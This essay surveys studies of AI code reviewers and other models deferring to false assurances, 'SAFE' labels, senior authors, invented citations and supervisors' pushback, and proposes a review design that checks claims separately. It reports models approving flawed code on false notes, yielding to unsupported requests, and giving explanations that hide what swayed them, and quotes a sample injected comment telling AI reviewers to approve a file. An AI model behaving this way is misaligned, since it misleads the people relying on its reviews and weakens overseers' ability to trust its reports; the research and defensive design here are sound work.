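When given false notes that a check existed, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and found one that it had missed with them. False notes that a check was missing made the model more accurate. It went to the operation in question, found the check, and passed the function more often than when a true note listed the check.

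Perhaps half of the 11-point fall in recall came from losing a useful hint. The true notes in this comparison included a warning about the missing check, which Liu and Gao replaced with a false assurance. Compared with no notes, true notes about the right operation had raised deepseek-chat's recall by about six points, though on a larger group of functions and not significantly. The reviewer of the invoice export has received no warning, so the remaining half of the fall is probably the better guide to its position.

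### Measuring deference in each direction

From the table, qwen-plus looks immune to false assurances. But it called 77% of functions vulnerable even with true notes, and a reviewer that flags nearly everything will find most flaws whatever anyone tells it. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of deference. Liu and Gao instead measured how far the false notes moved verdicts towards what the notes claimed:

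```
assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances
                  − share judged safe with true notes
                  (vulnerable functions only)

alarm shift     = share judged vulnerable with false alarms
                  − share judged vulnerable with true notes
                  (repaired functions only)

asymmetry       = assurance shift − alarm shift
```

A shift of 0 means the false notes had the same effect as true ones, and a negative shift means they pushed verdicts away from what they claimed. For deepseek-chat, the counts give an assurance shift of about +0.08 and an alarm shift of about −0.12, so the asymmetry is about 0.20. The assurance shift is smaller than the fall in recall because two of the ten missed flaws got no verdict. If notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, the asymmetry would be near zero.

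Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing the results for the four models in the table, so it might have fitted those models by chance. Before running seven more, they wrote down their prediction and planned analysis. The asymmetry in the new models averaged +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. It was positive for six of the seven; the exception, kimi-k2.6, called 79% of functions vulnerable and barely reacted to either kind of false note. False assurances significantly lowered recall in four of the new models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Liu and Gao published the record of their prediction only after collecting the data, so readers have only their word that the prediction came first.

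The size of the effect varies considerably, even for one model. On two further sets of functions, deepseek-chat's recall fell by nine and six points, and neither fall was statistically significant by itself. Across all three sets, which together contain 290 vulnerable functions, its recall fell by eight points. The recall of qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, fell by 11 points on a later set.

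These figures also allow a rough estimate of how strongly a deferential reviewer's approval indicates that a check exists. Suppose every function comes with a note that the check exists, which is true of the repaired functions and false of the vulnerable ones. Based on the table, deepseek-chat would pass about 67% of the repaired functions and up to 36% of the vulnerable ones, so its approval would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. In the invoice example, that would raise the chance that the ownership check works from 79% to about 87%, still well short of the 99% or so needed to skip the test. The model could also see whether the check was present in these functions, but the reviewer of the export function can't.

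### Able to check, but often not checking

The models' written answers give some idea of why assurances got through. The model deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but in only 28% of its answers to false assurances. The true rates are higher, because Liu and Gao counted disputes with a rule that looks for certain phrases and misses some. Two AI annotators who labelled a sample of answers found a smaller but still wide gap, with the false note rejected in 70 to 81% of answers to alarms and 43 to 50% of answers to assurances.

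Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm gives the model something to look for at a particular place, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking at that operation and spend its effort elsewhere. Models often repeated a false assurance as fact in their answers and moved on. Similarly, a reviewer told that the gateway has no ownership check might open the gateway's settings to see, while one told that it has such a check may go straight to the code that makes the PDF.

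Another possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms. A reviewer can refute an alarm by finding one line of code that does the check, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that no line does. There is good evidence from other tasks that language models struggle to detect when something is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI models that check clinical notes against transcripts of medical consultations. Each flawed note was paired with a correct version, and the AI judge was right if it scored the flawed one lower, which guessing would achieve half the time. Across eight designs, the judges were right in 79 to 94% of cases when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but in only 50 to 63% when they had removed one. *AbsenceBench* (2025) describes the same weakness in a simpler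 task, where models compared an original document with a shortened copy. It attributes the weakness to the attention mechanism, which lets a language model relate one piece of text to another but has nothing to attend to where text is missing.

To find out whether this explained their results, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same notes in a separate step and asked it only to check each claim against the code. It refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so the difference in the reviews seems to come mainly from whether it checked the claims rather than from its ability to refute them.

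Difficulty may still explain some of it. Most functions had several false claims, and the model refuted all of them for 48 of 57 repaired functions but only 36 of the 57 matching vulnerable ones. The test also used only one model. Each assurance cited a line, so the model could often refute it by reading that line. The engineers' sentence about the gateway cites no line, and for claims like it, the difficulty of showing that a safeguard is absent could matter much more than it did in this test.

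The checking step also gave more information about assurances than about alarms. The model rejected only 2% of true assurances but 45% of true alarms. By the likelihood ratios used earlier, rejecting an assurance multiplies the odds that it is false by about 38, while rejecting an alarm multiplies them by only about 1.8. So the model tended to skip the checks it could have learned the most from.

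Liu and Gao mention two more explanations that their data can't rule out. First, training can make AI assistants agreeable, and a model may agree most readily with a statement that leaves it less to do. Second, the instructions gave the model the role of a security auditor, which may have made alarms seem more important. Someone could test this second explanation by repeating the experiment with a prompt that doesn't mention security.

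Not every model behaves this way. On the main set, qwen-plus disputed 45% of false assurances and 36% of false alarms, and its verdict was right in 35 of the 37 cases where it disputed an assurance.

### How far the result carries

The experiment used only standalone functions. The models could not look at other files, run the code or ask anyone, and an AI reviewer with those abilities might check more. On the other hand, false assurances in practice are often harder to refute than these, so the experiment may understate the problem.

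The instructions also told the models that the analysis in the notes "is exact for this function's code", so a model that trusted the notes was partly following its instructions. The models may therefore have deferred to assurances more than they would have if the notes' quality were unknown. This doesn't explain the asymmetry, because the same sentence accompanied the false alarms.

All the models come from four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Nine of the eleven configurations ran without reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and the other two used a low reasoning setting. One of those two lost no recall when given false assurances. The other lost 14 points, measured on only 29 functions, so the study doesn't show whether more reasoning would help.

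The model with the most detailed results is also out of date. DeepSeek (2026) announced in April that on 24 July it would retire the name "deepseek-chat", which by then pointed to its V4-Flash model. DeepSeek has since replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash, which was one of the seven models in the replication. V4.1-Flash disputed 39% of false assurances, an improvement on its predecessor's 28%, but it still disputed false alarms more often (75%).

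### A label, an author and a request

Many safety claims are much vaguer than a note about one line of code. A reviewer may be told only that a scan found the code safe, or that a respected colleague wrote it. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested such cues on eight models. They used 435 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C/C++ functions, also from PrimeVul, and about 2,200 vulnerable pieces of Java and Python. They kept the code the same and changed only a sentence or so in the request.

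In one version, the request stated that an automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE". In another, the label was "VULNERABLE". The table gives each model's recall on the C/C++ functions.

| Model | No label | "SAFE" | "VULNERABLE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 82% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52% | 28% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 20% | 46% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39% | 21% | 49% |
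| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 85% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 61% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 88% | 93% |

Six of the eight models found more flaws when the code was labeled "VULNERABLE" than when it was labeled "SAFE". GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small 3 found more under "SAFE". Shahriar and colleagues also tried softer wording, telling the models that the code had passed or not passed its security checks. Mistral then found more flaws in code that it was told had not passed, while the wording made little difference to GPT-5.2. The softer reassurance also had a weaker effect on most of the other models.

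Most models found more vulnerabilities when the code was labeled "VULNERABLE", but they also flagged more of the repaired functions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing the label from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE" raised recall from 61% to 89% and the share of repaired functions wrongly flagged from 51% to 84%. Its precision fell from 54% to 52%.

Precision stayed close to 50% for nearly every model and cue. Flagging functions at random would have done about as well, because half of them were vulnerable. The models could barely tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version, with or without a label. The cues changed how often the models flagged code but hardly improved their ability to find the flaw. For example, when told that a senior security engineer had written the code, GPT-5.2 changed nine verdicts on flawed functions from "safe" to "vulnerable". It named the real flaw in only two of them,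 and in five it reported something clearly wrong.

The code author's standing mainly affected the open models, whose developers publish the weights. The request attributed the code either to a principal security engineer who had worked on Google's vulnerability research team or to a newly hired junior developer. On average, the five open models found 18 percentage points more of the flaws when the code was attributed to the junior developer. Most of that gap came from lower recall on code attributed to the senior engineer, not from extra suspicion of the junior developer. The three commercial models showed small differences overall, though 12 of Claude's verdicts changed in one direction and 15 in the other, which nearly cancelled out.

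The wording of the request affected every model. Shahriar and colleagues asked the models either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations. All eight found more flaws when asked to look for violations, by about 20 points on average. Here too, they flagged more of the repaired functions, by similar amounts. Compliance reviews usually ask the reviewer to verify that guidelines were followed, so an AI doing one may pass more code even before anyone tells it about a safeguard.

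The models had to answer at once, with an explanation of ten words at most. A reviewer that can't work through the code must rely mostly on its first impression and the label, so these effects are probably larger than they would be in a full review.

Liu and Gao read these results as a general change in willingness to flag code, unlike the asymmetry they found in their own study. The two findings may differ only in degree. On a rough version of their measure, with the unlabelled request as the baseline, the "SAFE" label moved verdicts on vulnerable functions towards safe by about nine points on average, and the "VULNERABLE" label moved verdicts on repaired functions towards vulnerable by about five. Six of the eight models reacted more to "SAFE", as in Liu and Gao's study, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted more to "VULNERABLE".

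### Comments that made no measurable difference

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, February 2026) points the other way. Thornton wrote 100 short pieces of Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. Eight models reviewed every piece without comments and then with comments falsely claiming that the code was safe. Some of these comments cited an earlier security review. Others claimed that the safeguard was elsewhere, and one sample comment said that the API gateway validated the input, which is very close to the engineers' note.

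The comments had no significant effect on any model. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the vulnerabilities without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 92%. The three open models started much lower, at 53 to 72%, and their changes ranged from a one-point drop to a five-point gain.

Thornton ran each combination only once and counted a vulnerability as found if the answer contained any of a list of keywords. An answer could thus count as a success even if it named the flaw only to dismiss it, for instance by saying that the gateway prevents it. Thornton audited 74 answers for this and found one clear echo of a comment among the 14 answers to the most elaborate comments. That is reassuring, but 14 answers are too few to rule out a rate of one in five. Because all the code was vulnerable, the study also can't show whether the comments made models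 less likely to raise false alarms.

### What could explain the difference

With 100 samples, the test could have missed a moderate effect in any one model. If the comments had made a strong model miss five more vulnerabilities and find no new ones, the result would still not have reached the usual threshold for significance. For Llama 3.3, 23 verdicts changed between the two conditions, so losses would have had to outnumber gains by 11 to be significant. That difference is as large as deepseek-chat's fall in Liu and Gao's main set.

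But sample size isn't a good explanation for all eight models together. Thornton's counts add up to 48 detections lost and 53 gained with the comments, in 773 comparisons. A rough 95% interval for the average effect is from a two-point fall to a three-point rise. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than that because every model reviewed the same samples. Even so, an average fall of eight or eleven points is very unlikely under those conditions, unless the keyword scoring hid it.

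Differences between models explain part of the conflict. Thornton's study and that of Shahriar and colleagues both tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they roughly agree on how reassuring claims affect these models. The "SAFE" label did not change GPT-5.2's score and lowered Gemini's by three points. The studies clearly disagree on Llama 3.3, which both also tested. Its recall fell by 24 points with the label and by one point with the comments. Since the model was the same or nearly the same, some other difference between the experiments must matter.

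How specific the claims were doesn't explain the differences in results well. Liu and Gao found that models deferred to claims about a particular operation and line, which the models could check. Shahriar and colleagues also found deference to a one-word label that gave models nothing to check. Thornton's comments were between these two in specificity.

The type of defect is a more plausible explanation. Thornton's samples were mostly 15 to 60 lines long and modelled on well-known patterns, such as building a database command out of text that a user typed. Ordinary scanners could detect all of them. Someone who recognises such a pattern has found the flaw, whatever the comment beside it says. Shahriar and colleagues found that prior verdicts moved recall by about 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about what the program does, compared with about 10 for flaws with a recognisable pattern.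 But the type of defect can't be the full explanation either, because 10 points is still much more than Thornton measured.

One of Thornton's samples was a Java program with a flaw in its authorisation logic, spread over several steps. Three of the five commercial models missed the flaw when the misleading comment was present, and this was the only sample on which the same comment misled more than one model. A single sample proves little, but the result may be relevant to missing ownership checks, which are also authorisation flaws.

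Where the claim appears might also matter. Shahriar and colleagues put the label in the request itself, so it came from the person asking for the review. Liu and Gao supplied the notes together with a statement that the analysis was exact. Thornton left the claims in comments inside the code, so they came from the developer under review. A model may sensibly give more weight to what its user tells it than to what the developer wrote next to a flaw. None of the studies tested this, although it would be easy to test by putting the same sentence in each place. If models do weigh claims this way, pasting the architecture note into the reviewer's instructions makes deference more likely than leaving it among the files under review.

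Liu and Gao's results are probably the best guide for the invoice export, because the flaw is a missing check rather than a visible pattern, and the claim is about that check. Thornton's study is still a good reason to doubt that every reassuring comment will mislead every reviewer.

### Newer models and their own assumptions

Many of the models in these studies are no longer current. GitHub (2026) announced in July that on 1 September it would drop Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Copilot, though some individual subscribers would keep Sonnet. It also dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than the Gemini 2.5 Pro that both Thornton and Shahriar and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as active, and none of the three studies covered it. The newest models may be better at checking, or they may just be better at finding flaws, in which case a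 false assurance could do less harm.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), an October study, used somewhat newer models but measured something different. Two security experts read the explanations that four models gave for their verdicts on 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were right about 60% of the time, not far above guessing. The explanation depended on assumptions about other code or the project's usual practices that the model could not verify in 19% of GPT-5.5's answers, 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 34% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

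Hu and colleagues also give an example of an outdated comment, which implies that a function removes an entry completely when it only takes the entry out of an index. The model correctly called the program vulnerable, but it treated the comment as accurate and identified the wrong line as the cause. A second AI that judged the explanation also treated the comment as accurate. A developer who followed that explanation might have changed the wrong line and left the flaw in place.

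In another case, Claude Sonnet 5 assumed a safeguard that nobody had told it about. It approved a Linux kernel function on the assumption that the kernel always calls it with valid data, which it described as "an accepted kernel convention". A reviewer that does this could also assume that the gateway checks ownership, and approve the invoice export without reading the engineers' note.

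## How AI models treat explanations, citations and seniority

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but these mostly leave it to the model to decide how far to believe an architecture note.

### What developers tell their models about documents

In an early version of its Model Spec, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to assume by default that file attachments, quoted text and tool outputs contain "untrusted data". A tool output is whatever a program returns to the model, such as a search result or a configuration file. The model should treat any instructions in such material as information rather than orders.

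That rule protects a reviewer from a code comment such as "AI reviewers must approve this file". It helps less with the engineers' note, which makes a claim about the gateway but gives no instruction. A model that treats the note as information still has to decide whether it is true. Kumar and Chopra (2026) make the same distinction in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, writing that a model could ignore a document's request to override its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the task.

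OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and described the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. That may help a reviewer work out what the vendor wants from the review, but it doesn't show whether the gateway compares owners. OpenAI also expects models to be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, which applies directly to a safeguard that nobody has confirmed. Mowshowitz compared the two most recent versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

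Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. Most of its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) concerns the factors and priorities that its model Claude should weigh, because the company wants Claude to understand situations well enough to work out suitable rules itself. With the engineers' note, Claude would presumably consider who wrote it, when, and what would happen if it were wrong.

Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns on the constitution's web page that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Someone has to test the models to find out what they do with an unsupported statement.

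### Two explanations, one document

In November 2026, Wang published such a test of nine models on six accounting cases. One involves the manufacturer that has two payment plans but documents for only one, and the other five have the same structure. In each case, management's figure is $1.1 million below the audit team's, and the evidence supports a figure halfway between them.

Each model acted as the assistant to a senior associate on the audit. Wang did not tell the models how to treat an undocumented explanation, which should carry no weight. Each model worked through every case eight times, for a total of 432 trials.

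The models reached the supported figure in 371 trials and accepted management's figure in 36. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma 4 31B and Granite 4.2 30B accounted for 34 of those 36. In another 23 trials, the models kept the audit team's figure, which doesn't account for even the explanation that management had documented. Granite did worst, giving each of the three figures 16 times. Qwen3.8 27B, which is slightly smaller than Granite, was right in all 48 of its trials.

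Wang then sent each model a message from the audit partner supervising the work, a fellow associate, or the client's chief financial officer. The sender called the model's estimate too high or too low and asked for a new one, without giving evidence or a reason. Wang counted a model as yielding if it moved its estimate more than $110,000 in the requested direction, and included only the 371 trials in which the model had started from the supported figure.

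| Who asked, and for what | Six GPT-6 and Claude models | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 27B | Granite 4.2 30B (16 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chief, lower | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Partner, lower | 2% | 100% | 90% | 19% |
| Fellow associate, lower | 1% | 11% | 35% | 13% |
| Finance chief, higher | 4% | 92% | 4% | 0% |
| Partner, higher | 25% | 100% | 92% | 13% |
| Fellow associate, higher | 19% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

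The finance chief persuaded the models to lower only 2 of the 371 estimates, one from Qwen and one from Granite. But Gemma and Qwen lowered theirs almost every time the partner asked, although the partner had no more evidence than the finance chief. A partner's review comment is a legitimate part of an audit, but it isn't evidence about whether a customer will pay.

When the GPT-6 and Claude models changed their estimates, they mainly moved them in the cautious direction. They raised their estimates in a quarter of trials at the partner's request, compared with 4% when Wang only asked them to confirm or revise their answer. With the partner's request, the rate was 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Raising the estimate is a mistake even though it sounds safer, because it gives management less credit than its documents support. An AI code reviewer with the same habit might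 add unsupported findings after a senior colleague called its review too lenient.

In the invoice example, the engineers are like the finance chief because the review concerns their own work, and whoever ordered the review is most like the partner. If that person says the finding about the export function is too severe, a model that behaves like Gemma or Qwen may withdraw it, even though nobody has tested the gateway.

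Wang also tested hints of personal gain. In some messages the finance chief added that the company would soon be hiring and that the associate would have a good chance "if this audit goes well". The models then referred the matter to someone more senior at the audit firm in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 when the finance chief instead added a remark about moving offices. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the GPT-6 models escalated in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Hints also made models less likely to yield. Most of these models seem to recognise an improper offer from a client, but that ability doesn't help with an honest but mistaken note from engineers.

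Wang suggests that the models behave alike where the profession's norms are explicit, as with a client's unsupported opinion, and differ where the norms leave room for judgment. The experiment was not designed to explain the models' behavior.

It also covered only one type of task, and the pressure was mild, since nobody named a figure, threatened anyone or asked twice. The challenge results show only whether models keep a correct answer, not whether they would correct a wrong one. The case files also listed the evidence item by item, which may have helped the models a great deal.

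### A salesperson's word, without the records

Models did much worse in a September experiment in which they could not see the evidence. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) used 100 sales calls from a public benchmark. The model reads a transcript and decides whether the customer is a suitable prospect. Reasons to refuse include an order that costs more than the customer's budget and an installation that would take too long. These depend on the seller's price list and installation policy, which are not in the transcript.

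The sales representative said in all 100 calls that the timing would work, and in 76 of them that the price would too. In one example, the representative says the order fits the budget and installation takes a day, but the order is $1,400 over budget and installation takes three days. The company's records contradicted the representative in 31 deals. Seven models that read only the transcripts missed the problem in 87 to 97% of those deals. Claude Fable 5.1 missed it in 29 of the 31.

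The transcript did not show whether the representative was right, and a careful reader would have noticed this. Balakavi, who works at AmpUp, acknowledges that the design does not prove that the reassurance caused the errors. Nearly every failing deal included a reassurance, which left only three without one for comparison.

Given the price list and policy, the older model GPT-4o-mini found more of the real problems but reported so many false ones that its share of fully correct answers fell from 41% to 18%. Newer models handled these records better. When Balakavi gave models the price list and asked them about each possible problem separately, Claude Sonnet 5 was fully correct in 76% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 43%.

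A strong model can reject management's explanation, as in Wang's results, and still accept a false assurance about code, as many models did in the code-review experiments. This may be because the gap was easier to find in Wang's files, which were short and named two items but included documents for only one. A model could find the gap by looking for each item's document. Language models are often poor at noticing what is missing from a text, but here they could tell what to look for from management's explanation.

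A missing check in code is harder to find, because the reviewer has to rule out every place where a programmer might have put it. The reviewer can't do that for the invoice export, because it can't see the gateway's code. It has the engineers' assurance but no records, much like the models that read only the sales calls.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and there are others. The models have probably read many times that an auditor must not rely on management's word, but may not have read an equally explicit rule about code comments. The models Wang tested are also newer than most of those in the code-review experiments. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by giving the same models both Wang's cases with the documents scattered through a long file and a code review with a short list of the claimed checks and the evidence for each.

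### "Verified" answers and invented citations

Sometimes a claim comes with a sign of authority instead of evidence. Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had given correctly without it. Hedged wording had the weakest effect in all five models on which the researchers compared wordings, and "verified source" had the strongest.

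In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. To see whether models process the two cues differently, Kumar and Chopra examined the numbers a model computes as it reads. They found one pattern associated with a source's endorsement and another with a user's, and subtracted each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points but agreement with wrong users by only 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong users by 42 points and with wrong sources by 11. Two other models showed broadly similar results. Training a model not to give in to users may therefore leave much of its deference to documents in place.

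These were trivia questions, and the models already knew the answers they abandoned. The reviewer of the invoice export has no knowledge of the gateway to check a wrong document against, so it might defer more easily. But it may be able to run a test, which the models in this experiment could not.

Citations have a less predictable effect. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a test with 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The prompts combine true and false claims with real and invented citations in equal numbers, and each claim also appears without a citation. A separate AI model compared each answer with the known truth and marked whether it was a hallucination, which here includes denying a true claim as well as accepting a false one.

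Invented citations raised the hallucination rate on true claims in all seven models tested, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The rate rose from 18 to 37% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 32 to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Real citations also raised it in six of the seven models. This suggests that citations don't simply make models more trusting, since that should have made it easier for them to accept a true claim.

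When claims came with invented citations, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini made fewer mistakes about false claims but more about true ones, as if the citations made them doubt the claims. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more mistakes about both. So an AI reviewer that reads a note citing an unfamiliar security standard might accept the note too readily or report a working safeguard as missing.

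The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. Prompts that began with "According to" and the source tended to produce the most errors, while those that gave only an author and year usually produced the fewest.

These figures call for some caution because four of the models answered only about 15,000 prompts each, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a model denied a fact or made some other error. The "real" citations for general-knowledge claims came from other fields and did not support the claims, so some doubt about them was reasonable. Khurana and colleagues also describe a true claim with an invented citation as the worst combination for every model, but their figures show that Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation.

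An October test is closer to a reviewer's work, because the model has to judge an answer that someone else wrote. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 pairs of answers, each with one correct, plain answer and one wrong answer that cited invented studies and institutions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71% and Gemma 4 26B 51%, which is about the same as guessing. The questions were not the main difficulty, since all three models scored above 92% on questions from the same collection when the wrong answers were merely worded more confidently than the right ones.

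A warning in the instructions about false signs of authority raised the scores to 91, 83 and 75%. But the warning was specific to the trick being tested, and a builder will not always know which trick to warn about.

### Reasons that leave out what moved the verdict

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found that an AI reviewer's explanations can be no help to a supervisor trying to catch this kind of deference. They asked two models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose the better of two answers and briefly explain why. A sentence in the prompt labelled each answer, for example as the work of a human expert or of an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the answers.

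When choosing between two answers to everyday factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first 62% of the time if labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time with the labels swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time after the swap. Gemini's choices shifted less on these questions, from 58% to 42%.

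Neither model's explanations referred to a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead, and a supervisor would find them reasonable.

Each comparison used only 100 pairs of answers, so the smaller shifts, of three to seven points, could be chance. The researchers tried the "expert" label only on GPT-4o. They asked for only a brief reason, and a longer one might have mentioned the label. In Liu and Gao's code-review experiment, models reasoned step by step and often repeated the false assurance in their answers, so a reader could see that it had influenced them.

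Asking a model to check its own verdict for bias corrects only some of its errors. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 106 of its wrong choices and corrected 28. When it failed to correct a choice, it typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still described the choice as unbiased.

A model could therefore approve the invoice export because of the engineers' note but explain only that the code is clear and handles errors well, which might be true. To find out whether the note affected the verdict, the vendor would have to run the review several times with the note and several times without it, and compare the results.

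## Setting up the review so that claims get checked

Instead of finding out afterwards whether the engineers' note swayed the reviewer, the vendor can design every review so that the reviewer looks at the code first, and so that a separate step checks the note before the verdict depends on it. The work then goes in this order:

1. Review the code without the claims, and write down what it leaves open.
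2. List the claims that would settle the open points.
3. Check each claim against evidence in a separate step.
4. Return the results to the reviewer, including the claims that proved false.
5. Run a live test if the stakes justify one.
6. Decide.

Most of the evidence for the first four steps comes from Liu and Gao. After measuring deference, they tried eight remedies on deepseek-chat and one of them also on qwen-plus. The table shows how each remedy changed the share of flaws found when the notes contained false assurances. The "trial set" is 237 pairs of functions that the researchers set aside to compare remedies.

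| Remedy | Functions | Flaws found despite false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | Up 11 points, not significant |
| Delete all assurances | Main set | No effect |
| Print the cited line of code beside each note | Main set | No effect |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Main set | 64% → 82% |
| The same rewording | New functions | 38% → 45%, not significant |
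| Ask for a verdict before showing the notes | Trial set | Up 5 points |
| Check claims separately, withhold the refuted ones | Trial set | Up 6 points |
| Check claims separately, show the refuted ones | Trial set | 59% → 72% |
| The same check | New functions | 54% → 66% |
| The same check, with qwen-plus | New functions | 78% → 84%, not significant |
| Verdict before the notes, plus the separate check | Trial set | Up 6 points |

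### Look at the code first

To test the value of a first look, Liu and Gao had the model review a function and give a verdict before it saw any notes. They then gave it the notes and warned it that the tool behind them was sometimes wrong. They told it to change its verdict only if it had confirmed a note in the code and that note gave it a concrete reason to.

This was the only remedy that made true notes more useful, raising accuracy by five points when the model received all of them. It did little against false assurances. Combining it with the separate check gained only six points on the trial set, compared with 13 for the separate check alone. The instruction to keep the first verdict may be the cause, since a model that has already approved a flawed function then needs a strong reason to reverse its verdict. A builder could avoid this by having the first look produce open questions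 instead of a verdict, although Liu and Gao did not test that version.

For the invoice export, the first look might produce the note "The function never compares the invoice's owner with the caller. It is safe only if something else does." Anyone who later reads an approval can see that the approval depends on the gateway, even if the reviewer's final explanation mentions only clear code and good error handling.

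The first review should leave out people's claims about the code but include the surrounding code. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reviews with and without surrounding code on 12 proposed changes that lacked a required check. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5.5 blocked one of the 12 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro blocked none. With PRGuard, the researchers' own review system, which also collects related code from the rest of the project, GPT-5.5 blocked six and V4-Pro blocked five.

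Comments are harder to separate because they sit inside the code. Liu and Gao cite an experiment with misleading comments. In that experiment, separating the code from unverifiable comments protected AI reviewers better than telling them to distrust the comments. The vendor could strip the comments for the first look and restore them for the next step, since some explain what the code is supposed to do.

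### List the claims the verdict depends on

The list should keep accurate claims because they help a reviewer direct its attention, even though hiding the whole note may seem easier. When Liu and Gao deleted all assurances, the share of flaws the model found fell by 10 percentage points in functions whose assurances had been true.

The list needs each claim's exact words, where they appear, and which open question they would answer. The engineers' sentence breaks down into the six statements about the ownership check, and its nine copies count as one entry. The developer's remark that the export "uses the standard PDF library" can stay off the list, because the choice of library would not affect whether the wrong customer gets the invoice.

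The reviewer's own assumptions belong on the list too. The model's assumption that "the framework normally handles this" is a claim about a safeguard, with no better evidence behind it than the engineers' claims have.

A list can also narrow the review too much. In a preliminary experiment with 30 pairs of functions, Liu and Gao's model correctly judged both versions in 10 pairs without notes. With the notes presented as a checklist, it did so in only five or six, because it passed more functions once it had dealt with every item. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the risk is easy to understand. After the last item, the reviewer should still ask how one customer could get another's invoice in a way the list doesn't cover.

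### Check each claim by itself

The remedy that worked best used a separate model call to check the claims. The prompt contained the function, a numbered list of claims, and instructions to check each claim against the code only, quote the deciding line, and answer "confirmed", "refuted", or, if the code could not settle it, "unclear". The model was not asked in this call whether the function was vulnerable.

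On the main set, deepseek-chat confirmed 90% of the true assurances and 10% of the false ones, so a confirmation multiplies the odds that an assurance is true by about nine. If the same rates held for the gateway, and the model confirmed the ownership check by reading the gateway's code, the chance that the check works would rise from 79% to about 97%. That is a large gain for little effort, but the remaining doubt still justifies the wrong-customer request.

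If the checker can read only the export function, the right answer about the gateway is "unclear". The checker then has to say what would settle the question, and the builder has to supply it: the gateway's code and live settings, the list of routes, and perhaps another function that handles invoices safely. Tests submitted with the change are weaker evidence because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a developer's tests may encode the same assumption as the comments.

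Giving an AI reviewer access to the entire project may not be enough for it to find a flaw. Chen and colleagues gave Codex, a commercial coding agent, unrestricted access to three projects in which the key evidence was in a similar component not directly connected to the changed code. The agent reviewed each project twice and blocked the change in four of the six reviews, but it never identified the real flaw. A specific question, such as "Where does the gateway look up who owns an invoice?", gives the reviewer a better place to start.

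The checker doesn't need to know that a principal engineer wrote the note or that the vendor has a clean attestation, since knowing either could sway the answer.

### Why telling the reviewer to be sceptical is weaker

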